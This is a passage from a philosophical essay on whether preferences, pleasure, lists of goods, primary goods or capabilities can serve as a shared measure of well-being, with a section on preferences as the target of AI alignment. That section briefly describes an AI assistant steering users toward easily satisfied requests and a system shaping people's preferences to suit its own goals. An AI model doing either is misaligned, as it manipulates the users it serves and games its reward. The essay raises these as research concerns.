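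One intermediate proposal, from the philosopher Richard Brandt, is to confront people with the relevant facts repeatedly and vividly, and give weight only to the desires that survive. A year among friends might cure the grass counter of his obsession. But Brandt meant the procedure to be free of value judgements, so if the man went back to counting grass after that year, Brandt would have to accept that doing so was good for him.

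Fumagalli concedes that working out someone's informed preferences typically requires evaluative assumptions about welfare. He thinks this is not a flaw in the theory, because "welfare" is a partly evaluative concept. That answer may satisfy someone who wants a plausible theory of welfare, but it helps the officer less, since preferences attracted her by seeming to let her avoid taking a view on the value of skylarks or football.

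### Wanting something for one's own sake

More information doesn't solve the scope problem, since a perfectly rational and well-informed person can still hope that a stranger recovers. The philosopher Mark Overvold proposed counting only desires for things that couldn't possibly happen unless the person existed at the time, which excludes the stranger's recovery. But I can't do my duty unless I exist, so if doing my duty is what I want most, Overvold's rule counts it as good for me even when it involves a terrible sacrifice.

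Barrett has a simpler solution. A father who wants his daughter to win a prize might want it for her sake or for his own, and the desire could be equally strong either way. Barrett concludes that a desire has four parts: the person who has it, what they want, how strongly they want it, and for whose sake. Something is good for a person to the extent that they want it for their own sake. You presumably want the stranger on the train to recover for *her* sake, so her recovery doesn't benefit you. A parent can want a child to be safe partly for the parent's own sake, which explains why the parent's life also goes better when the child is safe.

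This would be circular if wanting something for someone's sake just meant wanting it because it is good for them, but Barrett denies that it does. A mother might want her son to become a better person, for his sake, while believing that he is very well off as a villain and would be worse off if he were virtuous.

Barrett's solution seems to work for the cases it addresses, but it gives an awkward result in the dispute over the field. On this view, if Ruth wants the meadow purely for the skylarks' sake, losing it does her no harm, while Omar, who wants to play football himself, would be worse off without the pitch. An officer who weighed only their well-being would build the pitch, and Ruth could fairly complain that she lost because her preference was unselfish. The officer could count unselfish preferences too, but would then no longer be measuring how well people's lives go.

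Barrett doesn't claim to have solved the problem of worthless desires. The grass counter wants to count grass for his own sake, and someone might also want to have exactly 92 friends for his own sake.

### Accepting the verdicts

The remaining reply is that satisfying the odd preferences is good for the people who have them. Rawls gave this reply about the grass counter. He thought we would first look for other explanations, such as neurosis, but that if the man's nature really is to enjoy this activity and no other, then counting grass is good for him. The example is now famous as an objection to the kind of view Rawls used it to illustrate.

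The philosopher Sharon Street holds that what someone has reason to do depends entirely on that person's own values. Her critics ask about a Caligula whose one aim, even after considering all the facts and removing every inconsistency from his values, is to torture people for fun. Street accepts the disturbing conclusion that he has reason to torture. Some followers of Kant think that nobody could be like this, because anyone who values anything is committed to valuing other people. Moral realists, who believe in moral truths that don't depend on anyone's attitudes, think such a Caligula is possible but that torture is wrong whatever he values.

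She argues that this is less shocking once we imagine him properly. Real torturers usually have other values that conflict with what they do. A man with no such values would be more like an alien than like the historical Caligula, and it isn't obvious what mistake he would be making. The rest of us would still have good reason to stop him.

Street's claim is about reasons, not well-being, so someone could accept it and still deny that torturing people makes Caligula's life go well. But if a preference theorist accepts a similar verdict about well-being, Caligula's satisfaction counts as a benefit when we add up gains and losses, and if his desire to torture is strong enough, that benefit might outweigh his victims' suffering. Harsanyi avoided this by arguing that utilitarians should not count preferences based on sadism, envy, resentment or malice. Fumagalli notes that others resist such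 exclusions because what is good for someone differs from what is morally good. Harsanyi's exclusion might still be right as a rule about whose gains should count, but its justification has to come from morality, because nothing in the idea of a preference supports it.

Accepting the verdicts is at least consistent, and the verdict on the grass counter, who is happy and harms nobody, doesn't seem absurd. The verdict on the man with the radios is harder to accept. A preference theorist who wants to exclude him probably has to add that a preference must involve some feeling or some idea of what is good about its object.

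### Preferences as evidence

Hausman and McPherson avoid the odd cases by treating preferences only as evidence of well-being. On their view, your preference about the stranger on the train isn't evidence of anyone's welfare, because you weren't thinking of your own interests. But preferences are then informative only where people are pursuing their own interests and judge them well, and Hausman has acknowledged that these conditions often don't hold.

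Sarch objects, much as Weig did, that it is hard to establish whether preferences are reliable evidence of welfare without relying on a theory of welfare. Hausman replies that economists need some notion of what is good for people but not a finished theory. Everyone knows that health, happiness and enjoyment generally contribute to welfare, which is enough to recognise many good and bad judges of it. This reply has some force, since doctors could tell that a patient had a fever long before anyone had a good theory of heat.

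Hersch thinks such platitudes are not enough to guide policy, because they support other measures too. A government could ask people how happy they are or find out what they are able to do with their lives. Each method is reliable in some conditions, but sometimes two methods are both reliable and favour different policies. For example, the economist Richard Easterlin claimed that higher incomes do not reliably make people happier, though others dispute this. If he is right, a policy that gives people the higher incomes they prefer may do little for their reported happiness. Knowing that happiness and health are both generally good doesn't settle which measure to follow.

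Daniel Haybron and Valerie Tiberius proposed another way for governments to avoid choosing a theory, which they call pragmatic subjectivism. They argue that policy-makers should proceed as if well-being depended on people's attitudes, whether or not it really does, because a government should be able to justify a policy to the people it is trying to benefit. It should look at people's "personal welfare values", their views about what matters for their own welfare. Haybron and Tiberius think these values are more robust than preferences and likely to be roughly right, since most people value the things that are good for them according to all the major theories.

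Hersch objects that pragmatic subjectivism is either unnecessary or unsupported. Where all the major theories of well-being agree, for example about health or freedom from suffering, a government could use any of them and reach the same conclusion. Where they disagree, the government needs a reason to think that people's values are usually correct, and it can't check this without a standard of what is good for people. It also needs a way to separate people's values about their own welfare from their other values, which Haybron and Tiberius leave for another occasion.

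These objections seem right if the aim is to find out what is good for people. But Haybron and Tiberius could put more weight on what a government is justified in doing. It might defer to Nadia about her own life because it has no right to overrule her, even if she is mistaken. That would be a good reason to defer to her, but it would be a poor basis for a common currency, because respecting her view doesn't show how much she would gain from a stove or a school.

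Hersch concludes that nobody has given an account that is about well-being as a whole, guides policy and avoids relying on a substantive theory. He instead proposes a compromise between substantive theories, like one between three friends choosing a sport to watch. One loves ball games, another likes sports without physical contact, and the third likes team sports. They can all settle on volleyball, though it is nobody's favourite. Hersch takes one central commitment from each family of theories and arrives at the view that well-being consists of genuine experiences that the person endorses.

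Hersch's compromise avoids the scope problem, because you never experience the stranger's recovery. If Ruth emigrates and hears nothing more of the meadow, its survival doesn't benefit her either, on this view. But the grass counter's experiences are genuine and he endorses them, so the compromise leaves him as well off as the preference theory does. Nadia may endorse her life too. Combining the theories excludes things that only one of them would count, but it doesn't establish that some activities are more worthwhile than others.

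### Which things have preferences

A theory that makes preferences the source of value also needs to explain which things have preferences. Oesterheld (2015), in *Formalizing Preference Utilitarianism in Physical World Models*, tries to do this for a purely physical world with no agents specified in advance. He models the world as a cellular automaton, a grid of cells whose states change step by step according to fixed rules. Some patterns in the grid might behave like animals or machines, but the rules don't label them as agents.

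Oesterheld proposes to treat a utility function as a hypothesis about what a physical structure is for. If *s* is a structure at a particular time and *u* is a utility function, Bayes' theorem gives

P(u | s) = P(s | u) × P(u) / P(s).

P(s | u) is the probability that a roughly rational designer who wanted to maximise *u* would choose structure *s*, and P(u) is how plausible that goal is before considering the structure. Oesterheld suggests making P(u) higher for simpler goals.

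A thermostat shows how this works. Suppose there are only two hypotheses, that it is for keeping the room at 20 degrees and that it is for nothing, and that the first starts with a probability of 1 per cent. A designer who wanted a steady temperature might choose this exact structure one time in a thousand, while one who didn't care might choose it one time in a million. The probability of the first hypothesis then rises to about 91 per cent. But almost any object increases disorder in the world, so a designer who wanted disorder would have no special reason to choose a thermostat. The disorder a thermostat produces is therefore hardly any evidence that it is for producing disorder.

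The welfare of a structure *s* in a history of the world *h* is the sum of P(u | s) × u(h) over all possible utility functions *u*. Oesterheld adds up the welfare of every structure at every time to get the total for the world. He expects a rock to get mostly utility functions that give every history the same value, and so to make no difference to any decision.

This proposal has the widest possible scope, so nobody has to decide whether snails or machines can have interests. But it makes the problem of worthless preferences much worse. The thermostat's score of 91 per cent is high, and there are very many simple devices. The total also includes every finite collection of cells, so a creature and the same creature plus one neighbouring cell count separately. Oesterheld acknowledges that trivial agents with trivial preferences might dominate the total, and that this is hard to check because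 nobody can compute the total. He also says that he ignores the problem of comparing utilities between agents.

Most people would want to exclude the thermostat because it feels nothing or because nothing matters to it. Either reason goes beyond the formal idea of a preference that a structure's behaviour reveals.

### Preferences as the target of AI alignment

The dispute over whether preferences are what matters has practical importance for AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act on human values. According to the Institute for Ethics in Artificial Intelligence (2026), most AI systems in wide use rest on the assumption that if they follow people's preferences, they will also follow people's values. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) calls this approach "preferentist" and argues against it.

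In an argument that resembles Scanlon's, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say that people construct their preferences from reasons and values. A user's preference for one answer over another doesn't show whether she found it more honest, more helpful or funnier, and a system that doesn't know her reasons may guess wrongly about what she would want in a new situation. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest a model in which people evaluate the options by several distinct standards, weigh those standards against one another as far as they can, and then decide. Sometimes the weighing fails. Someone choosing between a democracy where she would risk poverty and a rich country without political freedom may neither prefer one to the other nor be indifferent between them, which a utility function can't represent.

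Expected utility theory describes how to pursue one's preferences but contains no standard for judging the preferences themselves. This matters more when a machine can change what people want. An assistant rewarded for satisfying requests, for example, might steer its users towards requests that are easy to satisfy. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that if alignment means only satisfying the preferences people express, there is no way to distinguish a system that respects those preferences from one that shapes them to suit its own goals.

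Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that AI systems should instead follow standards suited to their social roles, such as that of a good assistant, and that everyone with a stake should negotiate those standards. *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) rejects aggregated preferences for a different reason, arguing that even coherent and widely accepted preferences often lead societies into dysfunction.

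A defender of preferences could reply that much of this criticism applies to the quick comparisons engineers collect, not to informed preferences. If a user would object to how an assistant had changed her wants, her informed preferences already count against what it did. The defender could also ask where the standards for a good assistant would come from. People negotiating over these standards would choose among them, presumably according to what they preferred on reflection. If people's preferences didn't settle the matter, the developers' own idea of what is good for people might.

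Zhi-Xuan and colleagues can accept that preferences play a part in the negotiation while denying that an AI system should aim to satisfy as many of them as possible. Patients have preferences about medical ethics, but few want a doctor whose only goal is to give patients whatever they prefer. People can also agree on standards for a role while disagreeing about what is valuable. Ruth and Omar might both want a planning officer who is honest, hears both sides and takes no bribes. But if they want her to choose the use of the field that does more good, she has to know how much each of them stands to lose.

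## Pleasure, lists of goods and resources as shared measures

An officer who gave up on preferences could instead ask how much Ruth and Omar would each lose of the things that are good for people. Pleasure is the simplest candidate, because a hedonist has only one kind of thing to measure. Hedonists don't have to explain why more pleasure is better, but they need a unit to measure it in.

### Edgeworth's unit

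In *The Hedonical Calculus* (1879), the economist Francis Edgeworth proposed measuring pleasure in just perceivable increments, each the smallest rise in pleasure that someone can notice. He was extending the methods of psychologists such as Gustav Fechner, who studied how changes in a stimulus, such as a brighter light, affect what people feel. Edgeworth held that all just perceivable increments of pleasure are equal, whatever the kind of pleasure and whoever feels it. Suppose Omar's pleasure in an hour of football is 30 increments above zero and Ruth's pleasure in an hour of birdsong is 10. Then his hour is worth as much as three of hers. Edgeworth offered the equality of increments as a practical axiom and didn't claim that it could withstand "metaphysical subtleties".

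The economist Yew-Kwang Ng tries to support the axiom with a premise about majorities. According to Ng, in *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, a change is an improvement if at least half of the people notice that they are better off and nobody notices being worse off. It follows, more or less, that nothing is gained or lost overall if half the people go up by an amount just too small to notice and the other half go down by one. Now take four residents and make two such changes:

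| | Resident 1 | Resident 2 | Resident 3 | Resident 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First change | up 1 | up 1 | down 1 | down 1 |
| Second change | up 1 | down 1 | up 1 | down 1 |
| Result | up 2 | same | same | down 2 |

Neither change made things better or worse overall, so the first resident's gain exactly makes up for the fourth's loss. The same argument works for any two people, which means everyone's unit counts equally.

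The argument's premise already assumes a view about how to weigh people. Someone who suspects that Omar's barely noticeable pleasures are larger than Ruth's has no reason to accept that half the town's noticeable gains always outweigh the other half's unnoticed losses. Counting noticeable steps may also measure how finely a person discriminates rather than how much they feel. A wine taster might notice forty grades of pleasure in a drink where a thirsty walker notices five, yet the walker could be enjoying it more. *Weighted Utilitarianism, Edgeworth, and the Market* derives a sum in which each person's weight is one divided by their smallest noticeable difference, so someone who discriminates twice as finely counts for twice as much.

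### Capacity for pleasure

Edgeworth wanted a unit so that he could work out who should get what. Baccini (2025), in *Edgeworth's exact and naturally weighted evolutionary utilitarianism*, reconstructs the formula from Edgeworth's first book. A being's pleasure is

π = k(f(y) − f(β)),

where *y* is the amount of stimulus it receives, β is the least amount that gives any pleasure, and *k* is its capacity for pleasure. The function *f* rises more and more slowly. If *f* is a logarithm, one more unit of stimulus adds about k/y to a being's pleasure. The total is highest when k/y is the same for everyone, so a being with twice the capacity should get twice as much.

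Edgeworth believed that *k* depends on a being's place in the "order of evolution", and denied that utilitarians had ever meant a gorilla to count for one. He applied the same reasoning to human beings, and thought that a cultivated man had an advantage over a pauper. Baccini argues that the comparison with animals made giving some people's pleasures more weight look like neutral science, and that this justified existing hierarchies. Edgeworth accepted that the best distribution approaches equality in a famine, because no amount of refined pleasure makes up for extreme hunger.

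Amartya Sen's best-known objection to utilitarianism involves a difference in capacity like this. Sen (1979), in *Equality of What?*, imagines a disabled person who gets half as much utility from any given income as a "pleasure-wizard" does. Someone who wants the largest total will give the pleasure-wizard more of the money (two-thirds of it, if the logarithmic formula is right), so the disabled person will have less money as well as getting less utility from it. The objection is to adding pleasures up rather than to measuring them, since an official who wanted to help whoever was worse off could use the same measurements to give the disabled person more. But she would need to get them right, and Edgeworth's remarks about paupers show how easily prejudice can be mistaken for an estimate of *k*.

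### Similar brains and different answers

Hedonists can say more than Edgeworth did about why people's pleasures are comparable. Fischer and Sebo (2023), in *Intersubstrate Welfare Comparisons*, point out that we assume all humans can feel roughly the same range of good and bad because we share a history, an anatomy and ways of behaving. A doctor can tell without a theory that a patient with a severed artery is suffering more than one with a paper cut. If the first patient rates the pain at 10 and the second at 1, that is further evidence.

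This seems a good reply to Jevons, who thought one mind might be a thousand times more susceptible than another. A difference that large between two human brains would be surprising without some physical difference to explain it. But similarity doesn't rule out small differences. Omar might feel everything 20 per cent more intensely than Ruth, which could easily determine what happens to the field, and nobody would know. Their own reports don't settle it either. Fischer and Sebo cite evidence that some people overstate their pain and others understate it, and that racism and sexism affect how health workers interpret what patients tell them.

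Researchers have still tried to measure how good people's experiences are. Adler (2013), in *Happiness Surveys and Public Policy*, describes a study in which the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and colleagues asked working women in Texas to divide a day into episodes and rate each one from 0 to 6 on several scales. The score for good feeling was the average of three scales, including "happy" and "warm/friendly", and the score for bad feeling was the average of six others, including "frustrated/annoyed". Adler asks whether good and bad feeling belong on one dimension. A funeral might score 5 for both warmth and sadness, and a dull bus journey 0 for both. Subtracting bad from good makes the two episodes equal, which isn't obviously right. Two people can also mean different things by the same number, a problem Adler raises for surveys of life satisfaction.

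Pleasure passes the test of comparison in principle, since it has a zero and comes in amounts, but in practice only large differences are easy to see. It partly passes the test of value, since almost everyone agrees that pleasure is worth having, but many deny that it is the only thing worth having. If the council built the pitch but played recordings of skylarks behind a hedge, and Ruth never found out, a hedonist would have to say that she had lost nothing.

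### Harsanyi's list of basic desires

John Harsanyi, whose theorem relied on each person's utilities, also thought that people want more than pleasant experiences. In his late paper *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, he writes that nobody wants to live in "a fool's paradise", where success and love are illusions. He still defended a formal notion, identifying a person's utility with how far their life satisfies their informed preferences. But he noticed that people's basic desires are much the same, even though their preferences vary a great deal. His list of these desires, which expands one of Parfit's, includes comfort and security, freedom, health, suitable work, love and friendship, children, knowledge, beauty, ordinary pleasures, worthwhile accomplishments, and a life consistent with one's moral values.

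This is very close to an objective list. Scanlon had argued that people want such things because they see that the things are good. Harsanyi thought the reverse, that friendship is good for us because of needs that human beings share. Friendship would have no value in itself for solitary creatures who couldn't enjoy each other's company, even if they understood that a companion could be useful.

The officer might not care who is right about this, since she could use the same list either way. The list would also help her with Nadia, who left school at nine and now wants only a better stove. Harsanyi suggests that if most knowledgeable people value something highly and one person has no interest in it, we can usually assume that she would value it if she were better informed, unless something prevents her from benefiting. So the officer could count Nadia's missing education as a loss even though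 Nadia doesn't want it now. Nadia could rebut that presumption, but on an objective list theory, education would be good for her even if she knew all about it and still didn't want it.

A list of goods doesn't by itself provide a scale of value. Harsanyi stresses that two people with the same basic desires can have very different priorities, such as work or family. He also objects that Scanlon's theory gives no way to decide which of two assortments of goods is more valuable. To decide this, Harsanyi used the imaginative empathy of his earlier work, not his list, so his method has the problems that Broome and others found in extended preferences.

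Some comparisons don't need a scale. Happier Lives Institute's *The philosophy of wellbeing* (2020) observes that someone who is happy, successful, wise and loved has a good life on every plausible theory. Similarly, if one person has more of everything on a list of goods than another, she is better off however the items compare. A list that includes pleasure as one item does better than pleasure alone on the test of value, at least for those who care about more than how life feels, but worse on the test of comparison, because most choices involve more of one good and less of another.

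### Measures for people who disagree

A council also has to justify its decisions to people who would write different lists. One response is to measure the strength of people's claims on others instead of how well their lives go. Scanlon (1975), in *Preference and urgency*, calls a standard subjective if it depends only on the preferences of the people affected, and objective otherwise. He imagines a man who would go without a decent diet to build a monument to his god. The man's claim to help with the monument is weaker than his claim to help with getting enough to eat, even though he cares more about the monument. We seem to judge how urgent a claim is by an objective standard.

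Scanlon found the reasons for doing this inconclusive and possibly circular. It would be circular, for example, to say that food is urgent because it is important if our only evidence that it is important in the relevant sense is that claims to it seem urgent. Urgency also gives the officer little help with the field, since neither birdsong nor football is urgent, unless perhaps some of the town's children have nowhere else to exercise.

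John Rawls proposed comparing people by their primary goods, which include rights and liberties, opportunities, income and wealth, and what he called the social bases of self-respect. *Freer than others*, a review of Sen's work in the London Review of Books, describes them as multi-purpose goods that any reasonable person would want in most circumstances. Ruth and Omar can both use money and free time, whatever they think of skylarks. An official can find out what rights and income people have without knowing their thoughts or feelings. Rawls accepted that this measure ignores how much satisfaction people get. He didn't think someone who is miserable without expensive wine had a claim to more money than someone who is content with bread and beans, because he thought citizens could take responsibility for their aims.

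*Social unity and primary goods* uses primary goods to compare citizens in questions of political and social justice. They suit that purpose, but they can't settle questions that are much smaller. Ruth and Omar will have the same rights and the same income whatever happens to the field, so by this measure neither has anything to lose.

Sen objects that people differ in what they can do with the same resources. Suppose two women have the same rights and each has £20,000 a year. One uses a wheelchair, spends £5,000 a year on equipment and taxis, and still can't get into the town library because it has steps. On an index of primary goods, they are equally well off. Sen regards this as a mistake about what matters, because primary goods are means and not ends. A summary of his lecture *Equality of What* lists health, body size and climate as other things that affect how much use people can make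 of the same goods.

He proposed looking instead at capabilities, the things a person is able to do or be, such as getting around, being well nourished or taking part in the life of the town. The woman in the wheelchair might be so naturally cheerful that she enjoys life as much as anyone, but she still can't get into the library, and we would overlook that if we measured only her pleasure. Capabilities also suit the case of Fletcher's ascetic better than pleasure does. Someone who fasts and someone who is starving may eat equally little, but only the first could eat more. An official can make sure the ascetic has the chance of a comfortable life without insisting that taking it would be good for him.

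What people are able to do seems a better measure of value than primary goods, because few people want money for its own sake. But primary goods were attractive partly because they are easier to measure, since tax offices have records of what people earn and nobody keeps a record of what they are able to do.

### The index problem

Comparing people overall requires combining their scores on different goods into a single number. Philosophers and economists call this the index problem. Suppose Carla has a score of 8 for health and 3 for freedom, while Dev has 5 for health and 7 for freedom. The obvious method is to give each good a weight and add up the weighted scores.

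| Weights for health and freedom | Carla | Dev | Better off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 and 0.3 | 6.5 | 5.6 | Carla |
| 0.4 and 0.6 | 5.0 | 6.2 | Dev |

Carla comes out ahead if the weight on health is above 4/7 (about 0.57), and Dev does if it is below. People who had agreed to look at health and freedom instead of arguing about the good life will now argue about the weights, probably for the same reasons. For example, someone who thinks a good life is above all an independent one will want more weight on freedom.

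Even agreement on the weights might not settle who is better off. With 0.6 on health and 0.4 on freedom, adding the weighted scores gives Carla 6.0 and Dev 5.8. But someone could reasonably think that a very low score in one good spoils the benefit of the other, and so raise each score to the power of its weight and multiply the results. Carla then gets about 5.4 and Dev about 5.7, which puts Dev ahead. The scores also depend on someone's judgement that the step from 3 to 4 in freedom is as large as the step from 6 to 7.

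If Carla and Dev each choose their own weights, with Carla choosing the first row of the table and Dev the second, each is better off than the other by their own standard. Comparing Carla's 6.5 with Dev's 6.2 doesn't settle who is better off, because the numbers come from different formulas. Making everyone's weights add up to 1 is a normalisation, and it needs a defence just as the zero-one rule did. If the council instead averages the residents' weights, it is combining people's preferences again, this time about goods in general.

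Rawls avoided part of the problem by giving basic liberties priority over income and wealth, so that no amount of money can make up for losing a basic liberty. This priority is easier to accept for freedom of conscience than for every kind of freedom. If freedom always came before health, Dev would be better off than Carla even if he were dying.

A more modest approach is to compare people only when all reasonable weights give the same ranking. Eva, with 4 for health and 2 for freedom, is worse off than both Carla and Dev whatever the weights. If everyone agrees to add the weighted scores and to give health a weight between 0.6 and 0.8, they will also agree that Carla is better off than Dev. This approach leaves some pairs of people unranked, but it may be enough to identify those who most need help. So despite the index problem, lists, primary goods and capabilities often allow level comparisons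 at the extremes. They are much less useful when an official needs to know whether one person's gain is larger than another's loss.

### How Rethink Priorities compared species

These comparisons all assumed that the people involved had roughly the same nature. The research organisation Rethink Priorities has tried to compare humans with 11 kinds of farmed animals, so that charities could weigh spending on one against spending on another. Its *Welfare Range Estimates* estimate the gap between an animal's best and worst states as a fraction of the same gap in humans. They assume hedonism and that equal amounts of welfare matter equally, whoever has them.

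Nobody can observe how intense a chicken's pain is, so the researchers looked for traits that might go with intense feelings. They started from theories about what pleasure and pain evolved to do, such as helping animals learn or choose between options. They then searched the scientific literature for over 90 relevant traits, combined the results using several models, and adjusted them for the possibility that some animals experience more moments per second than humans. Finally, they reduced each estimate to allow for the chance that the animal feels nothing. Some of the results are below, with humans at 1.

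| Animal | Median | From 5th to 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Pigs | 0.52 | 0.005 to 1.03 |
| Chickens | 0.33 | 0.002 to 0.87 |
| Octopuses | 0.21 | 0.004 to 1.47 |
| Bees | 0.07 | 0 to 0.46 |
| Salmon | 0.06 | 0 to 0.51 |
| Shrimp | 0.03 | 0 to 1.15 |

The figure for chickens concerns the intensity of feelings at a given time and leaves out how long each animal lives, so it doesn't mean that three chickens are worth one person. Rethink Priorities illustrates its use with made-up numbers. Suppose a chicken's range is a tenth of a human's, and moving it out of a cage takes it from half as badly off as a chicken can be to a quarter as badly off. The gain is a quarter of a tenth, or 0.025, on a scale where 1 is the difference between a neutral human life and a healthy one. Moving 40 chickens for a year would then do as much good as giving one person an extra year of healthy life. With the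 median estimate of 0.33 instead of a tenth, it would take about 12 chickens.

That calculation assumes that a chicken's welfare can rise as far above zero as it can fall below it. If a human's welfare runs from −50 to 50 and a chicken's from −9 to 1, the chicken's range is still a tenth of the human's, but leaving the cage is worth 0.045, nearly twice the earlier figure.

The method has weaknesses, many of which Rethink Priorities acknowledges. The researchers recorded most traits as either present or absent, even though parental care, for example, differs greatly between humans and chickens. They found few studies showing that an animal lacks a trait, perhaps because scientists seldom look for such evidence. They don't find it plausible that bees have a larger range than salmon, but they kept the result because they had no principled way to change it. None of the figures can be checked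 against an independent measurement.

Other philosophers think the estimates are too high or too low. *The Moral Importance of Low-Welfare Species* (2025) argues that many fish, birds and small mammals plausibly have much smaller ranges than humans. Tatjana Višak denies that cleverer or more emotional species have a greater capacity for welfare, according to a review of her book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews (2024). Her view resembles the result about snails that Hausman found unacceptable in the zero-one rule. Christine Korsgaard, whom Fischer and Sebo discuss, doubts that such comparisons make sense. She holds that each species has its own form of life, and that we can judge how well an elephant is doing only by the standards for elephants.

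Anyone who rejects hedonism will also want different numbers. Rethink Priorities thinks rejecting it might reduce the animals' figures by about two-thirds but not much more, because pleasure and pain matter a great deal on most theories of welfare.

The intervals in the table are so wide that the medians deserve little confidence. A shrimp's welfare range could be zero or larger than a human's. Rethink Priorities calls the estimates placeholders, which seems fair. In *New Open Access Book*, Fischer, who led the work, stands by the vaguer claim that many farmed animals can probably have pains not much less intense than ours. Rough claims like this can still matter when the stakes are very unequal. In one of Fischer and Sebo's examples, someone who can save either an elephant or an ant from a burning house only needs to know that the elephant is likely to suffer more.

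### Agents that may feel nothing

Vera ranks a library above a car park but feels nothing about either, so a hedonist would say she has no welfare range. Pleasure fails the test of scope if her life can still go well or badly. A hedonist will say that it can't, and that pleasure covers every agent whose life can. Someone who thinks it would be bad for Vera if the council wrecked her plans will say that pleasure doesn't cover her when it should.

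People may not know whether an agent feels anything. Rethink Priorities handles this by multiplying its estimates by the probability that it does, and the same could be done for AI systems. Estimating how intense their feelings are, if they have any, would be harder. Traits such as learning from rewards may be evidence about an animal's feelings because animals share ancestors and have broadly similar nervous systems. Fischer and Sebo warn that if AI systems have feelings, these could differ from ours in origin, structure and function, so the same trait might indicate a very different amount of pleasure, or a state that isn't comparable with pleasure. They see a possible advantage in that an AI system, unlike an ant, might be able to describe its experiences, although they think it is reasonable not to trust such descriptions yet.

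Fischer and Sebo add that comparisons might be easier on other theories of welfare, because some of what matters would be observable. An official could find out whether Vera has achieved her goals, or whether she has whatever is good for agents of her kind. But this helps more with judging how Vera is doing than with comparing her to Ruth. Harsanyi's list came from needs that human beings share, and Vera may have no use for friendship, health or children. Rawls designed primary goods for citizens of a human society. Capabilities apply more widely, since any agent can do some things and not others, but someone still has to decide which of Vera's abilities matter. To compare a 9 for Vera's access to electricity with a 6 for Ruth's health, the officer would need a weight for each, and could no longer appeal to a common human nature in choosing the weights.

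## Whether agents with different values share a concept of good

Ruth thinks it would be good to leave the field as a meadow, and Omar thinks it wouldn't. They seem to disagree, but they may each have their own standard in mind when they say "good". If so, both could be right, just as two people on the telephone can both be right when one says "it's raining" in Leeds and the other says "it isn't raining" in Lagos. It would then be unclear what a common measure of good would measure.

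### Good, good for and good of a kind

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Theory* (2008) separates several uses of the word "good". "It is good that you came" is about what is simply good. "It is good for him to talk to her" is about someone's well-being. "That is a good knife" is about being good of a kind, which the philosopher Peter Geach discussed in 1956. A good knife is good *as* a knife, just as a good thief is good at stealing. It isn't both good and a knife in the way that a red knife is both red and a knife.

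Whether something is good of its kind depends on what people want such things for. Scanlon (2023), in *Understanding Good of a Kind and Good for in Terms of Reasons*, says the kind or the context has to supply a point of view, by which he means a set of possible reasons. A good hammer has the right weight and a handle that doesn't cause blisters. "Good pebble" makes no sense until someone explains that they need a pebble as a counterweight. "Good tiger" is puzzling because it could mean a fine specimen for a zoologist or a tiger that doesn't attack the neighbours.

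Many of Ruth and Omar's apparent disagreements disappear once they say which use of "good" they have in mind. They can agree that the field is a good nesting site and a bad football pitch, and that keeping the meadow would be better for Ruth while replacing it would be better for Omar. The remaining question is which option would be better, not just better for one of them.

Philosophers dispute whether that question makes sense. In 1903, G. E. Moore held that simple goodness couldn't be explained in other terms. He found "good for" puzzling, and suggested that what is good for Jack might just be whatever is good and in Jack's possession. Hurka (2020), in *Against ‘Good For’/‘Well-Being’, for ‘Simply Good’*, also argues that "good for" expresses no useful evaluative concept of its own.

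Geach and Philippa Foot took the opposite view. They thought that if "It is good that you came" means that your coming is a good state of affairs, then it has the same problem as "good pebble", because "state of affairs" is too general a kind to supply a standard. Judith Jarvis Thomson held that whatever is good is good in some particular way, such as being good for someone. If she is right, the council officer has to specify in what way a use of the field would be better, for example by asking which use would be better for the residents. Utilitarians, as Rawls understood them, would answer by adding up what is good for each person, but they can do this only if they already have a common currency.

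### Good relative to an agent

Another suggestion is that each agent has their own ranking of outcomes, so that the meadow is better relative to Ruth and the pitch is better relative to Omar. Philosophers introduced this idea to solve a different problem. Suppose Franz can prevent two murders, one by Hans and one by Jens, only by committing a murder himself. Most people think he shouldn't. But if everyone should bring about the best outcome, and one murder is better than two, it seems he should. Counting Franz's murders as especially bad doesn't help, because Hans would then have to commit murder to stop Franz. The proposed solution is that Franz's murders are worse relative to Franz, Hans's are worse relative to Hans, and each of them should do what is best relative to himself.

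Schroeder (2007), in *Teleology, Agent-Relative Value, and ‘Good’*, argues that nobody has explained what "good relative to" means. It can't mean "good for", because someone who makes a sacrifice to keep a promise may do what is worse for them. It also doesn't help to say that Franz's murders are worse than other people's from Franz's point of view, because they aren't in fact worse and his point of view would be mistaken.

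Defenders of "good relative to" could treat it as a technical term, like "electron", that gets its meaning from the theory it appears in. But then they might as well say that everyone should do what is most "orange relative to" them. The idea of doing what is best is attractive because people already understand "best", and Schroeder thinks it loses that appeal when the technical term replaces the ordinary word.

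The same objection applies to Ruth and Omar. If "better relative to Ruth" just means higher in Ruth's ranking, Omar can agree that the meadow is better relative to her and still oppose it. Some philosophers define the relation by what a person is for or against. This gives it a clear meaning, but the officer still has two rankings and nothing to compare them with.

### Good as what there is reason to favour

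A more promising idea is that Ruth and Omar share a concept of good that leaves open which things are good. "Desirable" means something like "right to desire" rather than "able to be desired", even though "visible" means "able to be seen". Similarly, according to fitting-attitude theories, to be good is to be fitting to value, just as to be admirable is to be fitting to admire. McHugh and Way argue in *Fittingness First* that fittingness is the basic idea, while Scanlon starts from reasons.

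In Scanlon's view, to call a meadow good is to say that its other properties give people reasons to respond to it in certain ways, such as protecting it or taking pleasure in it. If Ruth values the meadow for its skylarks, the skylarks are her reason, and the meadow's goodness isn't a further one. Philosophers call this the buck-passing account, because it passes the job of providing reasons from goodness to more specific properties. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitting Attitude Theories of Value* quotes Scanlon's description of being valuable as a "purely formal, higher-order" property.

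Scanlon explains "good for" in a similar way. Something is good for a person if they have reason to want it because of how it would affect their own life. He thinks Henry Sidgwick had the same idea. But Sidgwick was a hedonist, while Scanlon thinks it also matters whether a person's friends really care about them, even if the person never finds out. So he and Sidgwick share a concept but disagree about what falls under it. The concept doesn't limit how far such a disagreement could go, so two people could share it and disagree about every case.

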